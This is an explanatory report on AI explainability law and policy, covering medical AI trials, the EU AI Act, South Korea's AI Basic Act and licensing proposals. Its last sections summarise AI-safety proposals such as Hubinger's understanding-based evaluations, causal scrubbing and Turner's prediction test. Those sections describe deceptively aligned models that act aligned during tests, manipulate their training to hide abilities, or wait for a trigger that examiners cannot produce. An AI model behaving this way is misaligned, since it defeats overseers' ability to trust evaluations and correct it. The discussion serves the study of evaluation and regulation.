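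*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on how doctors respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
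|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists received no explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped. But they had the mammograms and the training to read them, and they still often followed the wrong suggestion. This is a problem for the Cures Act's fourth criterion, which relies on doctors using their own judgement when they can review the basis of a recommendation. A company that gives doctors enough information to disagree with a wrong recommendation has not shown that they will do so. However, the criterion does not cover software that reads mammograms, and real products may be wrong less often than this simulated one.

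A warning may be easier to provide than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that participants who classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI were less likely to adopt its bias if they were warned about its errors. The disease, the samples and the AI were fictitious, so doctors might react differently.

### When outcome evidence can replace understanding

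Trials can best replace an understanding of how a product works when the product has a defined use. A company can test a program that marks possible wrist fractures on adults' X-rays by running it on many such X-rays. It cannot do the same for a chatbot that answers any medical question, because a chatbot that advises well on antibiotics may still advise badly on dementia drugs. The company would have to test each important use separately or restrict what the chatbot may answer.

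The outcome also has to be measurable, and people must agree on what counts as success. A later scan can confirm a fracture. Death is as easy to record, but Babic and colleagues point out that an accurate prediction of when a patient will die does not settle whether a doctor should tell her. For organ allocation, counting survivors does not show whether the organs were distributed fairly.

Finally, someone has to keep checking the product after it goes on sale, since patients and software both change. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports of adverse events, including one death, for 36 of the 691 devices they studied. Companies had recalled 40 devices, mostly because of software faults such as lost scans or wrong doses. Hospital staff can notice a lost scan fairly easily, but a tumour that both the software and the radiologist missed may be discovered only years later, and nobody may then think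 to report the software. To find such errors, a hospital would have to compare the software's results regularly with what later happened to its patients.

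## The EU AI Act from 2021 and what providers must be able to explain

From 2 August 2028, the European Union's AI Act will generally require companies that sell hospitals high-risk programs for reading scans to show both that the programs are accurate and that doctors can interpret their results. American law, by contrast, in effect lets companies choose between explaining medical software and showing that it works.

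The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament voted for amendments in June 2023, negotiators agreed on a text that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems whose use is listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

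The delay did not change the central duty. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the wording in force since July 2026, marks no amendments to it.

### Which systems are high-risk

The list of high-risk uses covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Cabral reviews the entries in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*. The list includes credit scoring, tools that filter job applications, and software that watches students for cheating during exams, but not software that detects financial fraud.

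An AI system is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Much medical software qualifies this way. By August 2027, however, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products, including those in Article 13.

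The classification does not depend on how opaque a system is. A twelve-line scorecard for loans can be high-risk, while a neural network that nobody understands falls outside these rules if its use is not on the list. Cabral criticises the list as rigid because the Commission can add new uses by itself only within the eight areas.

A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even though it falls in a listed area, but it must document that assessment and register the system. This exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a credit-scoring company could not use it.

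Older systems get a larger exemption. If a company lawfully sold at least one unit before the deadline, it may continue to sell the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Companies will probably argue about whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. A vendor could launch an opaque recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

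### Four duties to explain

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it professionally. Most of the duties to explain fall on providers, who owe them to deployers.

| Provision | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Outputs the deployer can interpret, and instructions for use | Before market entry |
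| Article 14(4)(c) | Provider to the deployer's staff who oversee the system | A system whose outputs they can interpret correctly | Before market entry |
| Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e) | Provider to authorities and assessment bodies | A written account of the system's logic and of the measures that help people interpret it | Before market entry, then kept up to date |
| Article 86 | Deployer to the affected person | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | After a decision |

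Suppose an employer buys a tool that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The employer invites those who score above 50 to an interview, and one applicant scores 41.

Under Article 13, the provider must design the tool so that the employer can interpret the score and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the tool is and what could make it less accurate. When appropriate, they must also describe how well it works for particular groups, so the employer might learn that it is unreliable for people returning from a career break. "Where applicable", they must also describe what the tool can do to help explain its output.

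Article 14 requires the provider to let a human oversee the tool effectively. Under paragraph 4(c), the recruiter overseeing it must be able to interpret the score correctly, taking into account, for example, the available interpretation tools and methods. Paragraph 4 also covers awareness of automation bias and the power to override the result. If the provider supplies two explanation charts that show different main factors, as LIME and SHAP often do, the recruiter has interpretation tools that may not help them interpret the score correctly.

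Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation. Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. For a scorecard, "parameters" can only mean the points for each factor. For a neural network, it could mean the inputs, whose influence the provider can estimate, or the weights, whose relevance nobody could describe individually. The provider can describe the other items in point 2(b) without knowing what rules the network has learned, because its staff made the design choices.

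Point 2(e) of Annex IV requires providers to assess the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret the outputs. A provider must therefore consider the matter, though it may conclude that very little is needed. The European Union now lets small companies and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

These three provisions give the applicant no right to an explanation. Article 86 gives her that right against the employer, not the company that built the tool.

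### What the rejected applicant can demand

Article 86 entitles the applicant to a clear and meaningful explanation of the tool's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it applies even if the decision was not fully automated. A recruiter who read the application and then followed the tool's score would still have used its output as a basis for the decision.

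Under this wording, the employer could tell her only that the score counted for most of the decision and that hers was below the limit. Those might be the main elements of the employer's decision, but they would not explain why she scored 41. The Court of Justice required more than this for automated decisions under the GDPR, and a court could apply that reasoning to Article 86, though the text does not require it to.

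The right has other limits. It covers the listed uses except critical infrastructure, so a patient cannot rely on it when a scan-reading program is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. For that reason, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, which has its own rule in the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive. The directive requires lenders that process personal data automatically to explain the assessment of creditworthiness, including its logic and its effect on the decision. Article 86 therefore adds most where a person decides with a machine's help, such as on a job, a university place or a visa.

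It is also unclear when the right takes effect. The amending regulation sets new dates for Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 applies, the applicant could demand an explanation today. The employer would answer that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the Section 1 rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not yet apply. The employer's argument seems stronger, since it would be odd to enforce a right that depends on a classification with no legal effect yet.

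### Whether Article 13 reaches inside the model

A provider could satisfy Article 13 quite easily if "interpret a system's output" means knowing what a score stands for and how much to trust it, but might be unable to comply if the phrase means knowing how a neural network computed the score.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023), mostly researchers at the European Commission, concluded in *The Role of Explainable AI in the Context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explainable AI techniques nor bans black boxes, and relies instead on documentation and human oversight. Their worked example was exam-monitoring software. A university could reasonably act on an alert if it knew what triggers alerts, how often they are wrong and that a person must watch the recording first, all of which it could know without looking inside the network.

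In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) calls explainability one of the principles that underpin the Act and describes high-risk systems as falling under an "obligation of explainability". On his account, the Act does not say what providers must do to meet this obligation. He says that lawmakers still had to decide which explanation methods would count, and he expected technical standards to settle the question.

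The two papers differ less than their language suggests. Pavlidis does not claim that providers must trace a model's computation, and Panigutti and colleagues do not excuse providers from informing deployers. Both papers predate the Act's final wording.

The drafts give some support to Panigutti and colleagues. In June 2023, Parliament wanted providers to use all technical means available under the state of the art to make outputs interpretable. It also wanted users to understand in general how a system works, so that they could explain its decisions to the people affected. The final Article 13 contains neither passage. But the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in the GDPR despite a similar omission, so the omission in Article 13 gives little protection to a provider that has given its customers no useful information.

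The article's final wording requires providers to make the output interpretable and does not mention the model's internal computation. The item on explaining outputs applies only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such capability may have nothing to report. The main duty in the first paragraph has no such qualification, but it requires only transparency "sufficient" for the deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

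How much transparency is sufficient therefore depends on the use. A warehouse manager who receives a forecast of tomorrow's orders needs to know its typical error. A recruiter deciding whether to overrule an applicant's score of 41 probably needs to know what lowered it, since she cannot otherwise tell whether the tool misread the application. So Article 13 can require reasons for individual outputs in some uses without requiring anyone to understand the model's internals.

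*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* interprets the article similarly. It treats instructions for use as the means of compliance and focuses on what the deployer understands about the system's capabilities and limits. Besides the sample card for loans, it presents one for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a model's prediction of heart disease. A chart shows the credit for age rising as patients get older, so the doctor infers that the model would rate this patient a higher risk if he were older. For some patients, the model would predict a lower risk, because changing the age also changes the credit that SHAP gives to other facts, such as chest pain during exercise.

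The card shows whether the doctor can use the chart to judge the effect of age for patients like this one. To make the card, the provider's software takes the 50 most similar patients, varies the age of each and records how the prediction changes. It then draws the largest and smallest changes as a band on the chart. The doctor can use the chart this way if the band is narrow, but the card carries a warning against it if the band is wide. An inspector could repeat the test, so this is one of the few versions of Article 13 that someone could check with numbers.

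The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, recommends explainability techniques as a way to meet several parts of Article 13. The advice is sensible, but using such a technique does not prove compliance. A provider that includes SHAP with its product without describing SHAP's limits may make the output harder to interpret.

Article 13 ties the degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the same chapter, which do not include the duty to explain in Article 86. An employer that deploys a system may therefore owe an applicant an explanation that the provider was not clearly required to make possible. Employers would be wise to settle this in their contract with the provider.

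### Explanation or justification

Some lawyers think the argument over techniques misses what an affected person needs. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* gives two examples of what explanation software might tell a refused borrower: that her age of 55 contributed 40% to the refusal, or that she would have got the loan at 50 or younger. Even if both statements were accurate, she still wouldn't know whether the bank was entitled to count her age against her.

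In the paper, Łukasz Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone arrived at a conclusion and what supports it. Babic and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Technical explanations concern how a conclusion was reached, while legal disputes mostly concern what supports it. Górski argues that the right to explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. Otherwise, he says, companies can formally comply with transparency rules without helping anyone.

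The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and the information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Under these rules, a bank that refused someone a loan because of her friends on a social network could explain the decision truthfully but would still have trouble justifying it.

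Like the hospital that Babic and colleagues have in mind, a bank could defend an opaque model by justifying its choice of inputs and its cut-off. Such justifications are easy to abuse, however. The language models in Veldanda's experiment produced a justification for whichever decision they were given, and a bank's lawyers could do the same. A lawful reason protects the borrower only if it is also the actual reason for the score, so someone still has to run the model on altered applications to check. Górski's broad version keeps the technical account for this purpose. The duty would be much harder to enforce without that account, although it would be easier to satisfy.

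### Standards that are not ready, and providers that assess themselves

The phrase "sufficiently transparent" is too vague for an engineer to build to. For products, the EU usually has private standards bodies write the technical detail. Once the Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A critic would then have to show that the system fails those requirements even though the provider followed the standard.

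The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still developing the AI standards in October 2026, according to the explanation-cards paper. The European Union cited the late standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Pavlidis notes a concern that courts may struggle to review rules written by private organisations. Researchers have also not agreed on an objective way to evaluate explanation methods, so while the committees can specify what a provider must document and test, they cannot determine which of two conflicting explanations is true.

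For most listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and a provider can sometimes avoid this by applying harmonised standards in full. Systems in regulated products follow the procedure for the product, which often involves an independent body.

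A provider may not legally sell a recruitment tool that fails to meet Articles 13 and 14. But the company that wants to sell the tool is also the first to judge whether it is interpretable enough, and no authority has to check it beforehand. Because the standards are unfinished, the company also has no agreed test to apply. An honest provider might therefore hold back a tool that a less careful competitor would release under the same rule.

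### Inspections and fines

National market surveillance authorities can check a system after it goes on sale. They can obtain its documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They would usually learn more about a neural network by running it on test cases than by reading its code.

The Commission's AI Office directly supervises some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that are part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and certain systems provided by financial institutions. A recruitment assistant built by the developer of its underlying model would usually come under the AI Office, while a bank's credit model would usually remain with national authorities.

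Since July 2026, the AI Office has had the power to order companies under its supervision to provide access to their AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. During an inspection, its officials may question staff and record the answers. This is closer to a test of whether a company understands its product than anything in Article 13. But it happens after release, and the regulation sets no standard for a good answer. Staff who truthfully say that nobody knows why the model behaves as it does have not clearly broken the duty to answer.

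The Act has three main levels of fines. The maximum fine at each level is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, or the lower of the two for small companies.

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% |
| Most other duties, including a provider's duties under Articles 13 and 14 | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% |

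A provider with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, or 3%, for an uninterpretable system. The 7% figure often reported in headlines about the Act does not apply to transparency. In the 2021 proposal, the highest tier was €30 million or 6% of turnover, according to Pavlidis.

Article 86 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry the 3% fine, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends on national rules. For companies under the AI Office, the amending regulation changed this by letting the Office impose the 3% fine for breaches of any applicable provision, including Article 86. The Office can also add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company complies, for example by answering questions correctly.

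### General-purpose models

Article 13 does not apply to general-purpose models themselves, such as the one behind a chatbot. Separate rules have applied to these models since August 2025, though developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The developer must keep technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, training method and main design choices, and must give it to the AI Office on request. The developer must also tell companies that build on the model enough to understand its capabilities and limitations.

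The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, and must assess and reduce the risks. All these duties concern how developers built the model and what it does, so they can comply without knowing how it computes an answer.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to meet these duties. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories test their most capable models, decide whether the risks are acceptable and report their reasoning to the AI Office when they release a model. The chapter refers to a model's "propensities" as well as its capabilities, so signatories have to consider whether it tends to deceive or to act against instructions. Most of its example methods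 test behaviour, though it also mentions transparency into a model's written chain of reasoning as an emerging safety measure. Developers may study a model's internals to support their case, but signatories don't have to show that anyone understands those internals.

The code also has less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The European Union confirmed in 2026 that following a code of practice does not create a presumption of conformity, although developers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

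The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To evaluate a model, it may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. An examiner looking for a hidden mechanism would need the model's weights and activations, which the Act does not name. "Other technical means" might cover them, but a developer would probably contest that.

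Under Article 50, providers have a separate duty, which began on the same day, to make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, according to the European Commission's guidance. This duty has little to do with explanation, because telling someone that a chatbot is a machine does not help them understand its answers.

Article 13 also applies when a company turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk product. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on another developer's language model becomes the tool's provider and must make its outputs interpretable, even if the weights are on the developer's servers. The law requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the firm needs. The developer can share test results and known weaknesses but cannot explain what it does not understand about the model, so the firm may have to restrict what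 the tool does until its outputs are clear enough.

### South Korea's feasibility limit

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, deals more directly with the possibility that nobody can explain a system. It covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan decisions. Article 34 requires businesses that offer such systems to prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final result, the main criteria behind it and the data used in training. They must do so only as far as is technically feasible.

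Under the law's general principles, people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, but again only as far as is technically and reasonably possible.

A Korean lender can therefore comply with Article 34 while using a model that existing methods explain badly, as long as it explains what it can. Lenders can always meet this duty, because it requires less when the methods are poor. It requires more as they improve, so a plan that was adequate in 2026 might fall short a few years later even if the law stays the same. The weakness is that the lender knows its model best and has a reason to say that little is feasible. To challenge this, a regulator would need experts who could show that a better explanation was feasible.

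Article 13 of the EU AI Act has no general exception for what is technically impossible. Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" soften the requirement, but a provider that found no way to make its outputs interpretable for their intended use could not defend itself by arguing that nobody else had either. On paper, the European rule can bar a product that the Korean rule would allow.

Enforcement in South Korea is also lighter. A business that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The country's data-protection law may be more useful to applicants. Since March 2024, it has let people request an explanation of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

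## Licensing proposals from 2017 that require proof of understanding

Most companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU will judge for themselves whether their products meet the AI Act. Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide first. Lawyers proposed such licences for algorithms several years before the Act became law. Since 2023, some AI safety researchers have proposed a stricter condition, that developers of the most capable models must prove they understand what they have built.

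### An agency modelled on the FDA

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed that American companies be required to get approval from a new federal agency before selling certain complex and dangerous algorithms. A company would have to show that its algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use, and that the company would take satisfactory measures to prevent harmful misuse.

One of his examples is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city with one airport named after a World War II hero and another after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson said Toronto. Its engineers could suggest several reasons. For instance, Watson gave little weight to category names, and there are American towns called Toronto. But they did not know which was right and had no ready way to teach Watson not to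 repeat the mistake.

Tutt proposes that the agency sort algorithms by how hard their outputs are to predict and explain. His scale starts with a "white box" that follows fixed instructions. A "black box", whose behaviour is difficult or impossible to predict or explain, ranks higher, and systems that match human intelligence or improve themselves rank above that. The agency would leave the vast majority of algorithms alone and examine only the most opaque, complex and dangerous.

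A black box could still get approval, because Tutt's sample standards concern results. For example, the maker of a self-driving car would have to show with 95% confidence that the car had fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Even a fleet with no fatal accidents would have to drive about 265 million miles to show this. Over any shorter distance, a fleet with an accident rate exactly at the limit would have more than a 5% chance of having no fatal accidents. The test would require a lot of driving, but the standard would be clear, and nobody would have to explain the car's decisions.

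Tutt's comparison with medicines also suggests that regulators can approve a product without understanding how it works, since he notes that the mechanisms of many drugs are poorly understood. In 1938, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale, after a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous liquid normally used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, most of them children. A simple toxicity test would have prevented the deaths, even if nobody knew how the drug killed bacteria. Tutt thinks explanations would help investigators tell whether a self-driving car had crashed by mistake or to avoid something worse, but he doesn't make them a general condition of approval.

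The R Street Institute, in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, treats such proposals as part of an "onslaught" of regulation. More specifically, licences could protect established companies. A start-up with 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 53 years to complete those 265 million miles, while a large manufacturer might need only months. Powerful companies might also influence the agency that licenses them. Tutt acknowledges this risk but thinks dividing authority among many agencies would more likely lead to incoherence and inaction.

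### Unlawful until justified

Under Tutt's scheme, most algorithms would remain lawful without permission. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed "unlawfulness by default" for high-risk AI. Developers would assess the risk of their own systems and certify the result. If the risk was high, they would have to apply to a strict regulator, such as a data-protection authority, and prove that the system was lawful before launching it.

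*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) turned this into a fuller licensing scheme, in which developers would have to meet clear requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and that acting late can hurt the people a regulator wants to protect. When Italy's data-protection authority moved against ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, many users were distressed to lose services they had come to depend on. Malgieri and Pasquale think the orders were warranted, but that a check before launch would have avoided the choice between leaving users at risk and distressing them.

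They ask for justification as well as explanation because, as Górski also argues, an accurate explanation of a decision does not show that it was lawful. A justification must set out a standard and prove that the decision meets it. If a recruitment tool marks an applicant down for a two-year gap in her work history, the employer would have to show, among other things, that such gaps are relevant to the job and that using them does not unlawfully disadvantage women.

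Malgieri and Pasquale also have a practical reason. They think it may be nearly impossible to give the specific reasons for some deep learning decisions, and that a developer who cannot explain a decision should still be accountable for it in other ways. They take their standards from the GDPR's principles, which include fairness, accuracy, transparency and collecting no more data than necessary. To meet the transparency standard, a developer would have to say at least which factors the system considers and how much each matters overall. A developer could attempt this for a neural network with post-hoc methods, without anyone understanding the internal computation.

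Malgieri and Pasquale would license particular uses of a model. Researchers used machine learning to study people who had searched extensively for information about Parkinson's disease on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They found signs of tremor in how these people had moved their mouse months earlier, in patterns that no human could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a health provider use such a model for early diagnosis but refuse a licence to a company that wanted to use the same opaque model to discriminate against the people it identified.

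To address concerns about small companies, the proposals would start with the largest ones, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. Small companies would have lighter duties rather than exemptions, because even a start-up could do serious harm with software that grades students. The proposals are less clear about how far licensing should eventually extend. In some passages, only high-risk models are presumed unlawful, while in others every AI system would have to be justified before sale.

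They call the draft AI Act a "timid" version of their idea, partly because it kept the provider's technical file confidential. They would publish the justification, or a summary of it, so that people affected by a system could contest the developer's claims. They also describe the Act's conformity assessment as a form of official authorisation in advance, which overstates the role of officials, since the provider assesses itself for most listed uses.

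Licensing of this kind has some precedent in European data protection. Before the GDPR, Italian law required the regulator's approval for processing sensitive data, and the French regulator authorised some automated processing that affected people's social or economic position. Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their standard may not seem workable yet. Regulators would also need to be sceptical, because Veldanda's experiment showed that a plausible justification is easy to write.

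### Testing the developer

A regulator who checks results must assume that a system will behave after approval much as it did before. Hubinger (2023), in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, was concerned that this might be false for some models. A "deceptively aligned" model has aims that its developers did not intend, but acts as they want during training and testing because doing so serves those aims. It could pass every test of its behaviour and then act differently after release.

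Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, thinks a deceptive model would find it harder to hide its abilities than its aims. To find out whether a model can write malicious software, evaluators can train it on that task. If it deliberately writes bad code, the training will push it towards writing better code. To keep hiding the ability, the model would have to manipulate its own training, which he thinks would take considerable skill. Training doesn't put the same pressure on hidden aims, because a deceptive model can give the same harmless answers as an honest one and earn the same score.

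Evaluators who search for deception may therefore be testing a capable model that is trying to avoid detection. Hubinger thinks it may be easier to train a model that never becomes deceptive than to detect one that has. He also feared that regulators would settle on a standard that only required outside auditors to test behaviour. If passing those tests came to mean that a model was safe, companies would have little reason to do the harder work of preventing deception.

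He proposed evaluating the developer instead. In an understanding-based evaluation, developers would have to show that they knew what kind of model they had and why training had produced it. He would combine this with capability tests, so that developers of more capable models would have to show more understanding. He would also keep behavioural tests, which might catch the first deceptive model and allow researchers to study it.

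The case for making understanding a condition of deployment is much stronger if deception is a realistic possibility. Some models now behave differently in tests, though this does not show that they have hidden aims.

Hubinger expected the public to find his demand reasonable, writing that deploying powerful systems without understanding them was "very far from the norm in any other industry". Paracetamol is a counterexample, since doctors prescribe it without fully understanding how it works. But the argument that good trials can replace understanding is weaker for an AI model that might recognise a test and behave better during it, which a drug cannot do.

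### What would count as proof

Hubinger admitted that the main obstacle was that it was very unclear how one would prove that one understands a model. He had no test to propose, but he listed what he wanted from one. It should not prescribe a method, since techniques change and companies would more readily accept a neutral standard. Mechanistic interpretability could be one way to pass, but he did not want to require it. The test should also demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures, and ideally more as models become more capable. He was not sure that anyone had yet understood any model well enough to meet that standard.

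He considered several existing techniques, including causal scrubbing, which tests a claim about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Suppose a network has ten parts, and a researcher claims that only parts 3 and 7 matter for matching brackets in a text. In a simplified version, an examiner keeps the activity of those two parts and replaces that of the other eight with activity recorded on unrelated inputs. If the network still matches brackets as well as before, the claim passes.

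Hubinger objects that causal scrubbing checks whether the named parts are sufficient but not whether they are all necessary. A developer who has learned nothing about the network could therefore claim that all ten parts matter. The examiner would have nothing to replace, so the network would work exactly as before and the claim would pass with a perfect score.

In reply, someone from Redwood Research, which had developed causal scrubbing, described a version that penalised larger explanations. An explanation would also fail if an adversary could use the supposedly irrelevant parts to change the result substantially. This would deal with the empty claim, but regulators would still have to decide how small an explanation must be, and a true explanation of a complicated behaviour might be very large.

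The results of causal scrubbing also depend on the inputs chosen for the test. An explanation that holds on average over ordinary text may fail on the rare input that triggers dangerous behaviour. Hubinger therefore wanted guarantees about the worst case, since an average over familiar inputs would give regulators little more assurance than behavioural tests do.

Another candidate was the auditing game, in which researchers use their tools to tell models apart and work out how they differ. The game tests the tools, so a team could do well on many practice models and still misunderstand the one it wanted to release.

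Hubinger later suggested a test that starts from a known failure, such as a chatbot that sometimes threatens users. The developers would have to correct the failure by removing training data, without adding examples of better behaviour. Success would show that they knew which data had taught the model to make threats. When someone pointed out that this would require retraining the model, Hubinger agreed that it was too expensive to do literally for the largest models.

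He also suggested letting companies deploy models as long as they could explain every failure afterwards. IBM would have failed this test over Toronto, since its engineers could only guess at the cause. A long record of correct explanations would be real evidence that a company understood its models, but that evidence would come too late if one of the failures was catastrophic.

Finally, developers could predict how their model would behave in new situations. Hubinger objected that they might succeed without understanding anything, for instance by training a similar model and seeing what it did. Success on ordinary examples might also be weak evidence of how the model would behave in the dangerous case. A deceptive model could wait for a signal that examiners cannot produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor yet.

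### Turner's prediction test

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a precise version of the prediction test in 2023. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Under Turner's proposal, a government would supply prompts, and the developers would have to predict these probabilities without running the model. They could use other AI systems only if they could predict those systems' outputs to the same standard. This rule would stop developers from simply training a similar model and copying its answers.

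One of Turner's sample prompts is "In the year 2042, humans finally". Developers might predict a 4% chance that the next word is "unlocked" and a 1.5% chance that it is "achieved". Examiners would then run the model and compare. Turner wanted a fixed tolerance for the average error, measured in logarithms of the probabilities, but he did not give a full formula. One simple version would define the error for each word as

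error = |ln(predicted probability) − ln(actual probability)|

An error of 0.69 means the prediction was too high or too low by a factor of two. The figures below are invented. The second prompt is a question to the model about whether it will carry out a task.

| Prompt | Next word | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year 2042 | unlocked | 4% | 5% | 0.22 |
| The year 2042 | achieved | 1.5% | 1% | 0.41 |
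| Carrying out a task | yes | 60% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Carrying out a task | no | 10% | 20% | 0.69 |

The average error is 0.31 on the first prompt and 0.69 on the second, so the overall score is 0.50. With a tolerance of 0.55, the developers would pass. But Turner also suggested giving more weight to important prompts, such as those that try to turn a chatbot into an agent. If the second prompt counted three times as much as the first, the score would rise to 0.60 and the developers would fail.

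Using logarithms also penalises mistakes about rare words heavily. If a word has a probability of 0.01% and the developers predict 0.1%, the error is 2.3, although the word will hardly ever appear. Turner's suggestion of grading only the most likely words would avoid this. A real test would use hundreds of varied prompts, and the government would write new ones for every attempt so that nobody could memorise the answers.

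Developers would predict a few hundred of a model's outputs by hand to gain the right to run it millions of times. Any regulator with access to the model could check the result by subtraction, an advantage over most other conditions. The test would also reward companies for building more predictable models, and a company could not get quick approval merely by claiming that it had changed an approved model only slightly.

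Almost nobody could pass the test, however. Turner doubted that developers could pass without serious effort even for a model with two layers and 6.3 million parameters, a thousandth the size of a model with 6.3 billion. He thought they would also have to solve "superposition", the way a network packs several concepts into the same neurons. He suggested starting with a loose tolerance and tightening it over time. He also considered asking developers to predict only the general method a model would use in a programming task, but thought that would be far too easy.

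The test also has a gap, because government prompts cannot include a signal that nobody knows about. Turner hoped that developers would have to learn most of the important facts about a model to predict it so precisely. He still saw some risk that they would understand its parts but not foresee that it would become dangerous when writing long texts.

In June 2023 he withdrew the claim that passing the test would be enough to justify deploying a powerful model. He wrote that such models should probably be banned indefinitely, with the test as one tool among several. He later stopped endorsing the whole proposal because he no longer believed that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, would make models deceptively aligned. This removed his main reason for wanting such a strict test, though the test was still just as hard to pass.

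### Proofs and safety justifications

Testing predictions on a few hundred prompts covers only a sample of cases, whereas a mathematical proof could cover every case within its assumptions. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI should run only with a computer-checkable proof that it meets a stated specification. Interpretability would help by turning what a neural network had learned into ordinary code, which is easier to prove things about. They also proposed hardware that would not run software without the required proof.

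David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in 2024. It requires a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification according to that model. This guarantee may be a probability, such as a limit on the chance of harm.

Such a proof need not involve understanding the neural network. If an AI proposes a train timetable, a verifier can check that no two trains will occupy the same track without knowing how the AI devised it. Describing the world well enough is difficult. A proof about the timetable does not cover a fallen tree unless the model of the railway includes fallen trees. Specifying what a chatbot must never do to a person's interests is much harder than specifying a collision. A regulator could check such a proof quite mechanically but would need judgement to assess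 its assumptions.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, is a political plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It would ban some AI outright, such as systems that can break out of their environment, and create a licensing system for advanced models. Developers could deploy a system only if they had a valid safety justification. They would have more choice of evidence than if a formal proof were required, but regulators would have to decide which justifications were valid.

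### Halting when the tests cannot be trusted

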